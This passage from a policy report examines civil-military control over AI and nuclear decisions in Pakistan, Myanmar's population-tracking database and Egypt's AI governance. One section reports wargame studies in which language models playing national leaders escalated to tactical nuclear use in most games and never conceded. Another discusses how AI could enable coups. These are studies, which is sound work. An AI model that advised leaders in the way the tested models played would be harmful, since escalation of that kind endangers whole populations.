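American officials dealt with soldiers as well as ministers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted Lieutenant General Asim Malik, who was both national security adviser and head of Inter-Services Intelligence, and later telephoned Munir. Dar said publicly that Pakistan would consider stopping if India did, according to The Express Tribune's *No National Command Authority meeting planned* (2025). The two countries then agreed on the ceasefire over a hotline between their directors-general of military operations, who are army officers.

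Pakistan's civilian leaders approved retaliation in general and took part in ending the conflict. It is not publicly known who chose which Indian bases to attack, or whether Prime Minister Sharif separately approved the use of ballistic missiles.

### Was the nuclear authority called to meet?

The National Command Authority is the body of ministers and officers that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. On 10 May the military announced that Sharif had called it to meet, according to The Daily Star's *Pakistan PM calls meeting of body that oversees nuclear arsenal*. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif then said on television that it had not met and had no meeting scheduled, and the information minister did not immediately respond to questions, according to Malay Mail's *Pakistan’s defence minister rejects claims of nuclear discussions after military operation* (2025). To Vima quotes Asif as calling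 nuclear use "a very distant possibility".

Both statements could be true if Sharif called a meeting and then cancelled it. The military could also have made the announcement to alarm India or the United States, with or without Sharif's agreement. Or someone may have made a mistake. Asif was a member of the Authority, so he should have known about any meeting. Sharif briefed President Zardari that day, with Dar and the law minister present, according to the Office of the President of Pakistan's *Prime Minister Muhammad Shehbaz Sharif called on President Asif Ali Zardari* (2025). That was not a meeting of the Authority, and there is no public evidence that the Authority met.

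The announcement cannot have caused the American alarm of 9 May, because it came afterwards. The Stimson Center doesn't know what intelligence had worried Washington. It may have concerned preparations to fire conventional missiles, or a change in nuclear readiness. The Stimson Center points out that Pakistan could change its nuclear readiness without announcing a meeting of the Authority.

US officials were particularly concerned about the strike on Nur Khan because the base is just over a mile from the Strategic Plans Division, the military-run organisation that plans for nuclear war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. Pakistani officers under attack at night might have thought that India was aiming at the Division, though there is no evidence that it was. McClafferty calls cases like this inadvertent escalation, in which one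 side means to stay within limits but crosses a line that matters to the other.

### Who controls the nuclear forces now

Khan (2019), a former brigadier in the Pakistani army, describes in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* how the Authority worked before the recent changes. The prime minister chaired it, and the other civilians were the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, finance and the interior. The four senior officers were the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and the heads of the army, navy and air force. It had one committee for decisions about deploying and using the weapons, with the foreign minister as deputy chair, and another for developing them.

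Civilians outnumbered officers five to four on the Authority, but they had less power than their majority suggests because the Strategic Plans Division served as its secretariat. The Division, run by an army general and staffed by more than 100 officers, prepared war plans, budgets, storage arrangements and arms-control positions. Prime ministers generally approved its proposals. In Khan's view, the military has directed the nuclear command system in practice since 1977, regardless of who held office.

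The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaced every reference to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs with one to the army chief in his role as Chief of the Defense Forces. It also removed one seat on the authority and gave a new one to the Commander of the National Strategic Command. The amendment identifies the removed seat only by a letter. Judging by the order of members in the 2007 ordinance, which the Stimson Center lists, it was probably the army chief's old seat, which he no longer needed.

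If so, there are still four officers, but they are less independent of one another because the Chief of the Defense Forces now commands the other two services and recommends the new commander. That commander is an army general with a three-year term, and The Express Tribune reports that the chief must also recommend any second term. No court may question the appointment.

General Syed Aamer Raza, previously the army's chief of the general staff, became the first commander in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM appoints Gen Aamer as CNSC* (2026). The Quint, an Indian news site, says his office will oversee the operational integration of the strategic forces. It is unclear how he and the Strategic Plans Division will divide the work.

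The change of names could also affect who can exercise the Authority's powers. Khan writes that the 2010 Act let the prime minister delegate some or all of them to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or the head of the Strategic Plans Division. Under the amendment, the Chief of the Defense Forces would replace the chairman in that clause too. There is no public sign that Sharif has delegated any of these powers to him.

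Parliament abolished the chairman's office from 27 November 2025 but did not amend the nuclear law until August 2026, so for almost nine months the law gave duties to an office that no longer existed. Parliament backdated the amendment to cover this period but did not explain who had been carrying out those duties.

A single commander might reduce some risks. McClafferty draws on a theory of nuclear crises by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia McDonald, who argue that leaders can control escalation better when decisions are centralised, signals are clear and there is enough warning. The contradictory statements of 10 May were not a clear signal, and a single chain of command might prevent a repeat. But fewer of the people involved in a decision would now be free to disagree with the army chief. The prime minister still chairs the Authority, so much depends on whether he would be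 willing to disagree with the army chief.

### Kargil: what did the prime minister know?

The earlier Kargil conflict shows how uncertain civilian approval can be. During the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the season. From there they could fire on the road that supplied Indian forces further north. India discovered them in May and fought for about two months to drive them out. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons a year earlier.

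Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister at the time and the brother of the current one, said that the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, had kept the operation from him. Musharraf wrote in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), that officers had briefed Sharif several times before the fighting began. *From Kargil to the Coup* (2018), by the Pakistani journalist Nasim Zehra, dates the first full briefing to 17 May 1999, after the soldiers were already in place. Sharif may have heard earlier about support for fighters in Kashmir without learning that regular troops had crossed the Line of Control. Both accounts would then be partly true, but Sharif would not have made the decision.

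A similar dispute concerns nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, an aide to President Clinton, wrote that Clinton asked Sharif on 4 July whether he knew his military was preparing nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed taken aback. Musharraf later denied that the military had done so. Sharif agreed to withdraw the troops, and Musharraf overthrew him in October.

In 2025 civilian leaders knew about the conflict and supported the response, so Kargil is the stronger example of officers acting without informed civilian approval. The prime minister was shut out at the start of Kargil but could still order a retreat, although he lost office soon afterwards.

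### What is known about AI in the 2025 fighting

There is good evidence that drones were used in the conflict, but very little that AI was. India used the Israeli-made Harpy and Harop against Pakistani radars, and people in Pakistan found the debris. The Harpy can search for a radar signal and dive onto its source without an operator choosing the target. This is an old form of autonomy that doesn't need anything like a modern AI model. An operator can also steer the Harop, and it isn't known how much control operators exercised in May 2025.

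Indian army officers later told reporters that AI tools had combined sensor data and helped to identify Pakistani targets, with an accuracy of 94 per cent. They published no test data, so it is impossible to tell what the figure measured. Pakistani officers credited their success on 7 May to a better understanding of electronic signals, and outside analysts have speculated that Pakistan linked its radars closely to its fighter aircraft, but neither explanation requires AI.

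No public document shows that either side used a language model, or that AI chose a target or advised a leader, though such systems may have existed in secret. For now, the conflict is better evidence of who makes decisions under pressure than of how AI affects those decisions.

### Are military-dominated governments more likely to escalate?

Officers might be more willing than civilians to go to war because they train for it and tend to look for threats, or less willing because they know the harm it does. Political scientists have tried to find out which effect is stronger.

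Todd Sechser tested the two ideas in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (2004). He compared how often states started and escalated armed disputes when their militaries had more or less political influence. States with weaker civilian control were more likely to use force.

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks grouped authoritarian governments by whether the leader came from the military and whether other members of the elite could realistically remove the leader. Using data on pairs of states from 1946 to 1999, she found that civilian regimes with a removable leader started disputes about as often as democracies did. Juntas were more likely to start them, and so were regimes under one unchecked leader, whether an officer or a civilian. Military rule and unchecked leadership therefore each seem to make a state more likely to start disputes.

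The evidence is different for the United States, a democracy with firm civilian control. *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), by Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi, draws on surveys of American officers and civilians and the record of US disputes from 1816 to 1992. In the surveys, civilian elites without military experience were more willing than officers to use force for purposes such as protecting human rights. Officers preferred to fight less often but with fewer limits once fighting began. Similarly, the dispute record showed that when more political leaders were veterans, the United States started fewer disputes but used more force in those it did start.

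Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz debated the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Waltz thought it could make states more cautious, while Sagan argued that professional militaries have habits and interests that can make deterrence fail. Officers who expect war sooner or later may favour attacking early, while they still have an advantage. They may prefer buying more weapons to protecting the ones they have, and their fixed routines make accidents more likely. In the early 1950s, civilians in the United States rejected some officers' proposals for preventive war against the Soviet Union. Sagan feared that a new nuclear state under military rule would have nobody to reject such proposals. Waltz replied that soldiers have not generally been more reckless than civilians, and that any leader can understand what a nuclear war would mean.

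There are good reasons not to apply these findings directly to Pakistan. One is that armies often gain political power in countries that already have dangerous neighbours, and such countries would have more disputes under any government. Researchers can adjust for past conflict, military strength and geography, but probably not for everything that makes a rivalry dangerous.

The cases are also hard to classify. Pakistan had an elected government in 1999, so political scientists have debated whether Kargil was a war between two democracies, even though the army planned it. For the May 2025 conflict, it is unclear which side should count as having started it. India's elected government ordered the first air strikes but regarded them as a response to an attack by Pakistan.

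There are also far too few cases of a politically dominant army with nuclear weapons for statistical analysis. Pakistan's history is mixed. Musharraf planned Kargil, but as military ruler he agreed to a ceasefire in Kashmir in 2003 and held secret talks with India. The two armies renewed that ceasefire in 2021.

On balance, weak civilian control seems to make armed disputes somewhat more likely. This is an average, mostly across states without nuclear weapons, and it doesn't measure how likely Pakistan's officers are to use nuclear weapons. McClafferty's 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials suggest a more immediate danger. Both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, and this confidence encouraged them to take more risks with conventional weapons.

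### How AI could add risk

India's BrahMos cruise missile leaves less time to decide how to respond, because it flies at almost three times the speed of sound and can cover 300 kilometres in a little over five minutes. In 2019 Khan thought it unlikely that India or Pakistan would plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, because the distances were short and neither country could count on accurate warning. He expected them to launch only on orders from the top.

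An AI system that combined radar, satellite and intercepted data might detect an attack sooner and give ministers a few more minutes. It might also make launching on warning look practical for the first time, which could lead civilians to give up control before a crisis began. If the alert came four minutes before impact, there would be no time to assemble the Authority, so the prime minister would have to delegate the decision in advance. The system might also be unable to tell whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

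AI could give commanders false confidence that they can find all of an enemy's weapons. Suppose a country has 50 mobile missile launchers, and an AI model that analyses satellite images has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the model has only about an 8 per cent chance of finding all 50, and an attacker should expect it to miss two or three. A commander who hears that the model is "95 per cent accurate" might still think that a first strike could disarm the enemy. Real errors would probably not be independent, since one good method of camouflage could hide many launchers at once.

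The model could be dangerous even if it doesn't work, because Pakistan would have a reason to move its weapons out of storage early in a crisis if it believed that India could find its launchers. Khan notes that dispersed weapons are harder to destroy but more exposed to accidents and unauthorised use.

The risk that an AI system's advice doesn't reach ministers depends most on who governs. Khan describes a National Command Center where the military combines satellite, drone and other data into one picture for civilian and military leaders. An AI system there could recommend three responses to an Indian strike, with a warning that the first depends on a single doubtful radar track. Staff officers could choose the first, and the Chief of the Defense Forces could present it to the prime minister without mentioning the warning, perhaps because nobody told him about it.

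The prime minister could still refuse, but he would be deciding from a summary, and no civilian body has a staff comparable to the Strategic Plans Division that could check it. This could happen in any country, but it is more likely where ministers have no experts of their own and officers have little to fear from leaving something out. The software could send the same recommendations and warnings directly to ministers, but the army would have to agree to this.

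There is no public evidence that Pakistan has such a system. India could face the first two dangers as easily as Pakistan, because they come more from geography and technology than from the form of government.

### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

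On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both players moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the affected player.

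At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice further. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action.

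Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2. In open-ended games it was cautious, rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

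Two earlier studies also found aggressive behaviour. Rivera and colleagues (2024) reported that several models tended to escalate in simpler simulations. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts in many respects, but were more aggressive than the experts and more affected by changes in the scenario's details.

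None of this measures what real commanders do. Payne's study had no human players to compare with the models, and he calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". The games rewarded winning, so using a nuclear weapon could be a sensible move for a model when it would not be for someone whose family lived in Lahore. The models also had no staff to argue with, no soldiers to lose and no career to protect. Payne's games were contests between two players, whereas in May 2025 American officials and a military hotline helped to stop the fighting.

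The results are more useful as a warning about testing AI advisers. An army that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have concluded that it was cautious, but the model might have been less cautious in a real crisis with a deadline.

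## Myanmar: a population-tracking system under military rule

Myanmar's army has ruled the country, directly or through allies, for most of the time since 1962. From 2016 it shared power with an elected government led by Aung San Suu Kyi, and on 1 February 2021 it arrested her and took full control. Nearly 93,000 people have died in the civil war that followed, according to *Myanmar coup leader Min Aung Hlaing elected president* (Connor, 2026).

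Since early 2025, police, soldiers and immigration officers have checked people travelling within Myanmar against a national population database. Activists and local media call the software the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS). When Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) described the system in June 2025, the authorities had not commented on it. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials, resistance groups and people the officers have stopped.

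### Who holds office and command

Min Aung Hlaing, who had commanded the armed forces since 2011, led the coup. His government held elections in three phases between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, after banning any serious opposition. The army's allied party won more than 80 per cent of the seats. Fighting prevented voting in 102 townships, according to ABC News' *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticizes ASEAN peace plan* (2026). The new parliament elected Min Aung Hlaing president, and he took office on 10 April. He was still president in late November, when he was preparing to meet neighbouring leaders in Hanoi (DVB, *Myanmar regime leader to attend regional summits in Vietnam after ASEAN exclusion*, 2026).

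Min Aung Hlaing gave up his command shortly before parliament voted. His successor, Ye Win Oo, is a former intelligence chief who led the troops that arrested Aung San Suu Kyi. Six people told Reuters that Ye Win Oo's closeness and loyalty to Min Aung Hlaing were the key to his selection, and one analyst expected him to comply with the president for at least two years (Reuters' *Myanmar's former spymaster Ye Win Oo rises to become military chief*, 2026).

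The 2008 constitution, which the army wrote, reserves a quarter of the seats in parliament for officers and lets the commander-in-chief nominate the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. In October 2026 General Ko Ko Oo left the third most powerful post in the armed forces to run the home affairs ministry, which controls the police, according to a Burmese-language DVB report of 12 October. DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing appoints Yar Pyae as new Defence Minister* (2026) reports that the outgoing defence minister, Tun Aung, took over the Ministry of Digital Development and Communications that month. Pakistan's comparable ministry is the main civilian body with a claim to govern AI.

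Myanmar is therefore no longer formally a junta. Its president is out of uniform, and the army apparently obeys his orders. But he fits Bruneau and Croissant's category of military strongman better than that of a civilian leader, because his authority comes from the officer corps and one loyal successor, Ye Win Oo. If the two men fell out, it is hard to say whose orders the police at a checkpoint would follow.

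### From identity record to arrest

The Ministry of Immigration and Population holds the core records. In 2022 its staff began entering old paper files into a national database. By June 2023 the ministry claimed to have digitised 52 million personal records and 13 million household records, according to *Myanmar Military Junta’s Increasingly Powerful Surveillance Ecosystem Over Four Years* (Htaike Htaike Aung, 2025). Household records show who lives with whom, so police could use them to find a wanted person's relatives. The ministry also scans the fingerprints, faces and irises of people over the age of ten and gives each of them a ten-digit number with a QR code. It said it had done this for seven million people by August 2023.

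The figure of 52 million is the number of records, and the system may be able to recognise far fewer people. In its 2024 census, the same ministry counted 32.2 million people and estimated another 19.1 million in places its staff could not reach, for a total of 51.3 million. The database therefore apparently held more records than the country had residents. Emigrants, duplicates and people who have died could explain the difference. An immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that the paper forms were full of errors and that staff "often had to guess what was written."

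Phones come under a different ministry, Transport and Communications. Myanmar's elected government had already made people register their SIM cards, and after the coup the ministry enforced this much more strictly, with a deadline of January 2023. It gave a local company, Naung Yoe, a four-year contract worth about $2.3 million to build a registration system, and planned to check registrations against the identity database. Customers have to supply an identity number, an address and a photograph of their face, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar*. It is unclear whether this work has since moved to the new digital ministry.

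The home affairs minister chairs a committee that can order the interception of calls and messages under the Counter-Terrorism Law.

The elected government also bought cameras for "Safe City" projects in Yangon, Mandalay and Naypyidaw. The junta extended the network to at least five more cities, including Mawlamyine and Myitkyina. Htaike Htaike Aung names the Chinese companies Dahua, Huawei and Hikvision as suppliers and says the newer systems can recognise faces and vehicles. However, she only presumes that the cameras feed the PSMS, and it isn't clear which body operates them in each city.

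Someone then has to mark a record as wanted. This step determines who is in danger, and it is the least documented. The police and the army presumably both supply names, but no public rule governs who may add or remove them. Human Rights Myanmar reports that the authorities add the names of former political prisoners after releasing them under amnesties.

Police run checks on tablets at highway checkpoints, and immigration officers screen people at airports and border crossings. In Mon State, a young man described soldiers looking up his identity number on their phones, according to BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system*. Hotels and guest houses register their guests in a connected system, and another program picks out travellers who are eligible for conscription.

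A match can lead to detention on the spot, usually by the police. Police in Shan State reportedly arrested a student who did not know that the database listed her as having financed terrorism three years earlier. Others are only turned back. When a local official who had joined the strike against the coup tried to cross the border at Tachileik in April, an immigration officer showed him the words "Black List" on the screen and refused to let him leave (BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*).

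### How many people has it caught?

The best-known figure is 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. Human Rights Myanmar attributes the figure to the military and describes the arrests as the result of a nationwide face-matching system. Frontier Myanmar traces the same number to an Eleven Media report about police in Mandalay Region alone. BNI also says the region's police reported about 1,650 arrests, though over a shorter period, so the figure is probably regional. It includes people wanted for ordinary crimes and therefore does not measure political repression. Nobody has published how many travellers the police checked to make these arrests.

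The evidence for the figure of about 50,000 targeted people is weaker. It comes from the Spring Revolution Database, a group that collects evidence of the military's crimes, as reported in Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026). The group said that the PSMS was running version 1.2 and held the personal data of that many people. This detail suggests a source inside the system, but the group opposes the regime and so has reason to believe the worst about it, and Mizzima doesn't explain how the number was obtained.

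### Is it AI?

Officers at a checkpoint could check a traveller in three ways. They could type in an identity number and read the record, which doesn't require AI. They could use software to compare the traveller's face with the photograph stored under that number. Or they could use software to search for the face among everyone on the watchlist, so the traveller wouldn't need to show a card.

Campaign groups describe automatic face recognition, but Frontier Myanmar's sources said that in practice officials were checking details by hand against the database. A bus passenger's account supports them. A policeman entered data from identity cards into a tablet and picked out young people from regions with strong resistance forces because checking everyone would have taken too long. He would not have needed to select passengers if the system had recognised faces automatically.

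Both descriptions could be accurate in different places, or the system may have improved since mid-2025. In *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase*, Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok (2026) mention reports of iris scans at roadside checkpoints but acknowledge that the system's full impact is hard to measure. The starting date is also uncertain, since Human Rights Myanmar puts the national rollout in March 2024, a year before most other accounts date the highway checks.

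Accounts of who built the system also conflict. Khit Thit Media reported Russian help, while others name Huawei. According to the Spring Revolution Database, a Russian application runs on biometric data from Huawei. Frontier Myanmar could not confirm any of these accounts.

The lack of AI would make little difference for many travellers, because someone who hands over a genuine card is as easy to find by typing in a number as by searching for a face. Face recognition matters more for people who carry a forged or borrowed card or who only walk past a camera. So far, the regime has probably gained most from putting its paper files in one place and connecting police to them.

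### What a small error rate would do

If Myanmar does search faces against a watchlist, even an accurate system would produce many false alarms, because very few travellers are wanted. If cameras checked 1 million people and 1,000 of them were wanted, software that detected 90 per cent of the wanted people would give 900 correct alerts and miss 100. It would also wrongly match a small share of the other 999,000 people.

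| False-match rate | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

At the lower rate, more than half of the people the software flags are not wanted. At the higher rate, about eleven in twelve are not wanted, even though an official could truthfully call the software "99 per cent accurate" on innocent travellers.

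These rates apply to a whole search, in which the software compares one traveller with everyone on the list. With 50,000 people on the list, a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent per search allows only about one error in 50 million comparisons. The best commercial algorithms can achieve this with clear, front-facing photographs, but they do worse with poor images, such as those from a street camera at dusk. Doubling the length of the list would roughly double the wrong alerts unless the operators made the matching stricter and accepted more misses.

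The errors would probably affect some groups more than others. Human Rights Myanmar worries that developers trained the software mostly on the faces of men from the Bamar majority, and that it would therefore misidentify women and ethnic minorities more often. It offers no test results for Myanmar. But Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), who tested nearly 200 algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that false-match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten or more. If the rate were 1 per cent for one tenth of travellers and 0.1 per cent for everyone else, that tenth would account for more than half of the wrong alerts.

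If the system mistakes a traveller for a wanted person, an officer can prevent a wrongful arrest by checking the traveller's card and seeing that it belongs to someone else. This safeguard depends on good records, and Myanmar's are poor. It also doesn't help when the system identifies the traveller correctly but a clerk has wrongly marked that person as a fugitive. In that case, better face recognition makes the person more likely to be found.

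### Who could discover or correct a mistake?

The police are best placed to notice false alarms, and they have some reason to care, because thousands of wrong alerts would waste their time. A commander who compared alerts with confirmed identities could find out within a week how well the system works. But an officer at a roadblock can also make money from an alert. A driver told BNI that soldiers in Mawlamyine nearly arrested a teacher after checking her phone, and that she had to pay to be released.

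Ordinary people can find out what the database holds on them only by unofficial means. A teacher in Yangon who had joined the strike paid a broker 70,000 kyat (about $16) to look up his record, and he felt safe to travel once he learned that the strike wasn't on it. If it had been, he would have had nowhere to complain. Immigration staff can correct a misspelt name when someone comes in to register, but they probably couldn't remove a warrant.

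Courts offer little protection against surveillance. Weeks after the coup, the junta suspended three sections of a 2017 privacy law. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar facial recognition system threatens rights* (2021) explains that these sections had required two witnesses when police searched a home, and a court order for surveillance or for detention beyond 24 hours. It is unclear whether judges have enforced any of these requirements since the new government took office. Myanmar has no comprehensive data protection law, and according to Human Rights Myanmar, appeals against surveillance orders go to bodies that the military controls.

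Parliament could in theory investigate, but officers and their allies hold most of the seats. That leaves journalists and exiled researchers, who can document individual cases but cannot calculate an error rate without the alert logs.

The seven control questions have these answers for Myanmar:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who obtains compute? | The communications ministry for SIM registration (documented); the buyer of the PSMS is unknown |
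| Who holds the data? | The immigration ministry, with police and soldiers connected to it (documented) |
| Who chooses the models? | Unknown, as is whether the checkpoints use any |
| Who authorises use? | The home affairs ministry for interception (documented); commanders and police chiefs for checkpoints (inferred) |
| Who can test or stop a system? | The president and the armed forces (inferred); no independent body |
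| Who investigates harm? | The police and the army themselves (inferred) |
| Who makes and carries out international commitments? | The president makes them (documented); who orders the army to carry them out is unknown |

The table for Pakistan needed separate columns for civilian bodies and the armed forces. Myanmar's ministries still divide the work among themselves, but none is likely to refuse the military's requests.

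### Deserters and the need for soldiers' consent

The army also uses the system on its own members. The 1,657 people arrested in Mandalay included alleged deserters from the military and the police. BNI reports that an August order to local administration offices in Mandalay Region and southern Shan State listed deserters among the system's targets. The army has been drafting civilians since 2024, and Min Aung Hlaing said in July 2026 that conscription would continue, so more of its soldiers now have a reason to desert.

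This use is relevant to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize or hold power by force have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to fire and clerks have to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse, leak the plan or change sides. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, a coup collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group that controlled those systems would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Davidson discusses the argument at length in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

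Myanmar's recent history shows that such refusals harm a regime but may not bring it down. After the coup, large numbers of doctors, teachers, railway workers and civil servants stopped work in the Civil Disobedience Movement. They badly disrupted hospitals, schools and banks, but the junta survived, and many of the strikers are now on its watchlist.

The PSMS makes soldiers easier to control, but it does not replace them, which the argument's more extreme cases would require. A soldier who is too afraid to mutiny can still desert on a night bus, and if enough soldiers do so, their commanders lose the ability to fight. A tablet at every highway checkpoint makes desertion riskier. In Feaver's terms, the system makes monitoring easier, though here commanders are monitoring their own men rather than civilians monitoring the army.

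The system also directly replaces a little labour. The immigration officer who spoke to Frontier Myanmar said that staff used to search the storeroom for a lost identity record and now find it by typing. An office that needs fewer clerks is less vulnerable if they strike. But this is ordinary computerisation, similar to what has happened in tax offices in many countries.

Several things limit how far Myanmar supports the argument. The system still depends on people at every step, and some of them sell access to it. The checkpoints cover only roads that the regime controls, so they cannot catch a deserter who reaches territory held by the resistance. Frightened soldiers may also stay in the ranks and fight badly, or surrender at the first chance. Nobody has published desertion figures from before and after March 2025, so any estimate of the system's effect on desertion is a guess.

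A system used to track soldiers can also be used to track generals. Reuters has reported that Min Aung Hlaing sometimes detains senior officers to control potential rivals. He no longer commands the army, and Ye Win Oo built his career in intelligence. Whichever of them can track the other's supporters through travel and phone records would have an advantage in any future dispute. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with AI that does not exist in Myanmar, but either man could gain this advantage with only a database and a loyal administrator.

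### What suppliers and sanctions can do

Since Myanmar buys most of its surveillance equipment abroad, foreign companies and governments might be able to restrain it. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) collected records of international AI deals and found that China led in facial recognition, with 201 deals to 128 for the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not find the same pattern in AI imports from the United States, or in imports of other advanced technologies from China.

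This is good evidence that governments look for facial recognition when they feel threatened. It is weaker evidence that the purchases make them more repressive, because a government that expects protests might buy cameras and jail its critics for the same reason. A count of deals is also a poor measure of whether the products work once installed, which is the main uncertainty in Myanmar.

Checking a buyer before a sale also can't guarantee who will control the system afterward. Myanmar's elected government ordered the first Safe City cameras and started SIM registration, and the army later took over both. An exporter that checked in 2019 whether the buyer was democratic might well have approved the sale.

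Corporate withdrawals had mixed results. Police had used phone-cracking tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite and the Swedish company MSAB. MSAB stopped licences and updates after the coup, and Cellebrite said it had left the market earlier. Htaike Htaike Aung thinks the old tools may still open older phones, though they should become less useful as people replace their handsets. Telenor, a Norwegian phone company, left partly because it didn't want to comply with the junta's interception demands. It sold its network to a buyer with military links, so its customers lost the only operator that had publicly objected.

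Sanctions have mostly targeted the people in charge. In November 2026 Britain sanctioned four generals and a brigadier general, according to Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026). Such measures can make foreign banks and suppliers more cautious, but equipment already in place keeps working. The European Union has restricted sales of communications-monitoring equipment to Myanmar since 2018, which addresses surveillance more directly but binds only European sellers.

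In March 2021 the US Commerce Department extended its military end-user controls to Myanmar. Sellers need a licence for some otherwise ordinary goods, including certain computers and telecoms equipment, if they know or have reason to know that the goods are for a military end user. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police and intelligence agencies. The department also put the defence and home affairs ministries on its Entity List, so almost anything American sold to them requires a licence.

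The immigration ministry holds the database but was not among those listings. A company could sell the ministry American servers for issuing identity cards, and police could then search the records from their own tablets without receiving an American product. A regulator might require a licence on the grounds that the servers support the police, but the seller could reply that its customer was a civilian office that issues passports.

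US export rules are harder to apply to Chinese products. They cover foreign-made goods only if the goods contain enough American technology or come from certain American-controlled production processes. Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua are on the Entity List, which restricts what they can buy from American suppliers but does not stop them from selling cameras to Myanmar. China's government could stop those sales but has shown no sign of wanting to.

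Limits on advanced chips would have even less effect, because face matching needs little compute. As a rough estimate, one good gaming computer could compare a million travellers with a watchlist of 50,000 people in a few hours, and typing in identity numbers needs no special hardware. Some of the software is also free. In 2025, Myanmar began a digital identity pilot using MOSIP, an Indian-developed open-source platform that no supplier can withdraw.

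Export controls would probably work better if they considered who can access the database as well as who buys the software. A licence for identity software could forbid live access by police and soldiers, and the supplier could refuse to provide updates unless it can inspect the access logs. The immigration ministry could still issue identity cards, which people need for passports and may soon need for hospitals and schools. But the ministry could also take the software, refuse the inspection and keep running the last version it received.

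## Egypt: a civilian AI strategy beside a military economy

Army officers have held Egypt's presidency for most of the time since they overthrew the monarchy in 1952. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi was defence minister when the army removed Mohamed Morsi in 2013, and he became president the next year. His communications minister chairs the national AI council and the board of the data protection regulator. The army's influence over AI comes instead from owning companies, helping decide who may build on state land and managing much of the state's construction. The data protection law also exempts the defence ministry.

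### The AI council and its strategy

Egypt created its National Council for Artificial Intelligence in 2019. The council drafted the first national AI strategy, launched in 2021, and a charter for responsible AI followed in 2023, according to the International Science Council (2026). The second strategy, released in January 2025, runs to 2030. In his foreword to the National Council for Artificial Intelligence's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Sisi says the strategy aims to give Egyptians the skills to use modern technology.

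According to the OECD, the council brings together ministries, academics and companies, and works through projects such as irrigation software for farmers and diagnostic tools for doctors. It is unclear whether the defence ministry is a member. Unlike Pakistan's AI Council, Egypt's council meets. *Egypt's National AI Council Shares 2025 Strategy Wins* (Ibrahim) describes a session under the communications minister, Raafat Hendy, at which the council reviewed its progress. Its remit now includes quantum computing.

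The OECD also notes a new emphasis on "Sovereign AI", meaning that Egypt should build its own AI tools as well as use foreign ones. This would reduce foreign suppliers' influence, but it leaves open whether a ministry, the presidency or the army would hold the models.

### What the constitution reserves for the army

Egypt amended its 2014 constitution by referendum in 2019. The amendments gave the armed forces a duty to maintain the constitution, democracy and the civil state, in addition to their duty to defend the country (Constitute Project, *Egypt 2014 (rev. 2019)*, 2014). Officers who wanted to overrule an elected government could cite this new duty, much as armies do under the military tutelage that Bruneau and Croissant describe.

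The defence minister must be an officer and is also commander-in-chief. The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a body of senior officers, must approve the appointment. The 2014 constitution limited this approval requirement to two presidential terms, but the 2019 amendments made it permanent.

The military budget appears in the state budget as a single figure. The National Defense Council discusses the details, and seven of its fourteen regular members are the defence minister and other senior military officers. The heads of two parliamentary committees join its budget discussions, so a few members of parliament might learn that the army was buying AI chips, but the public would not.

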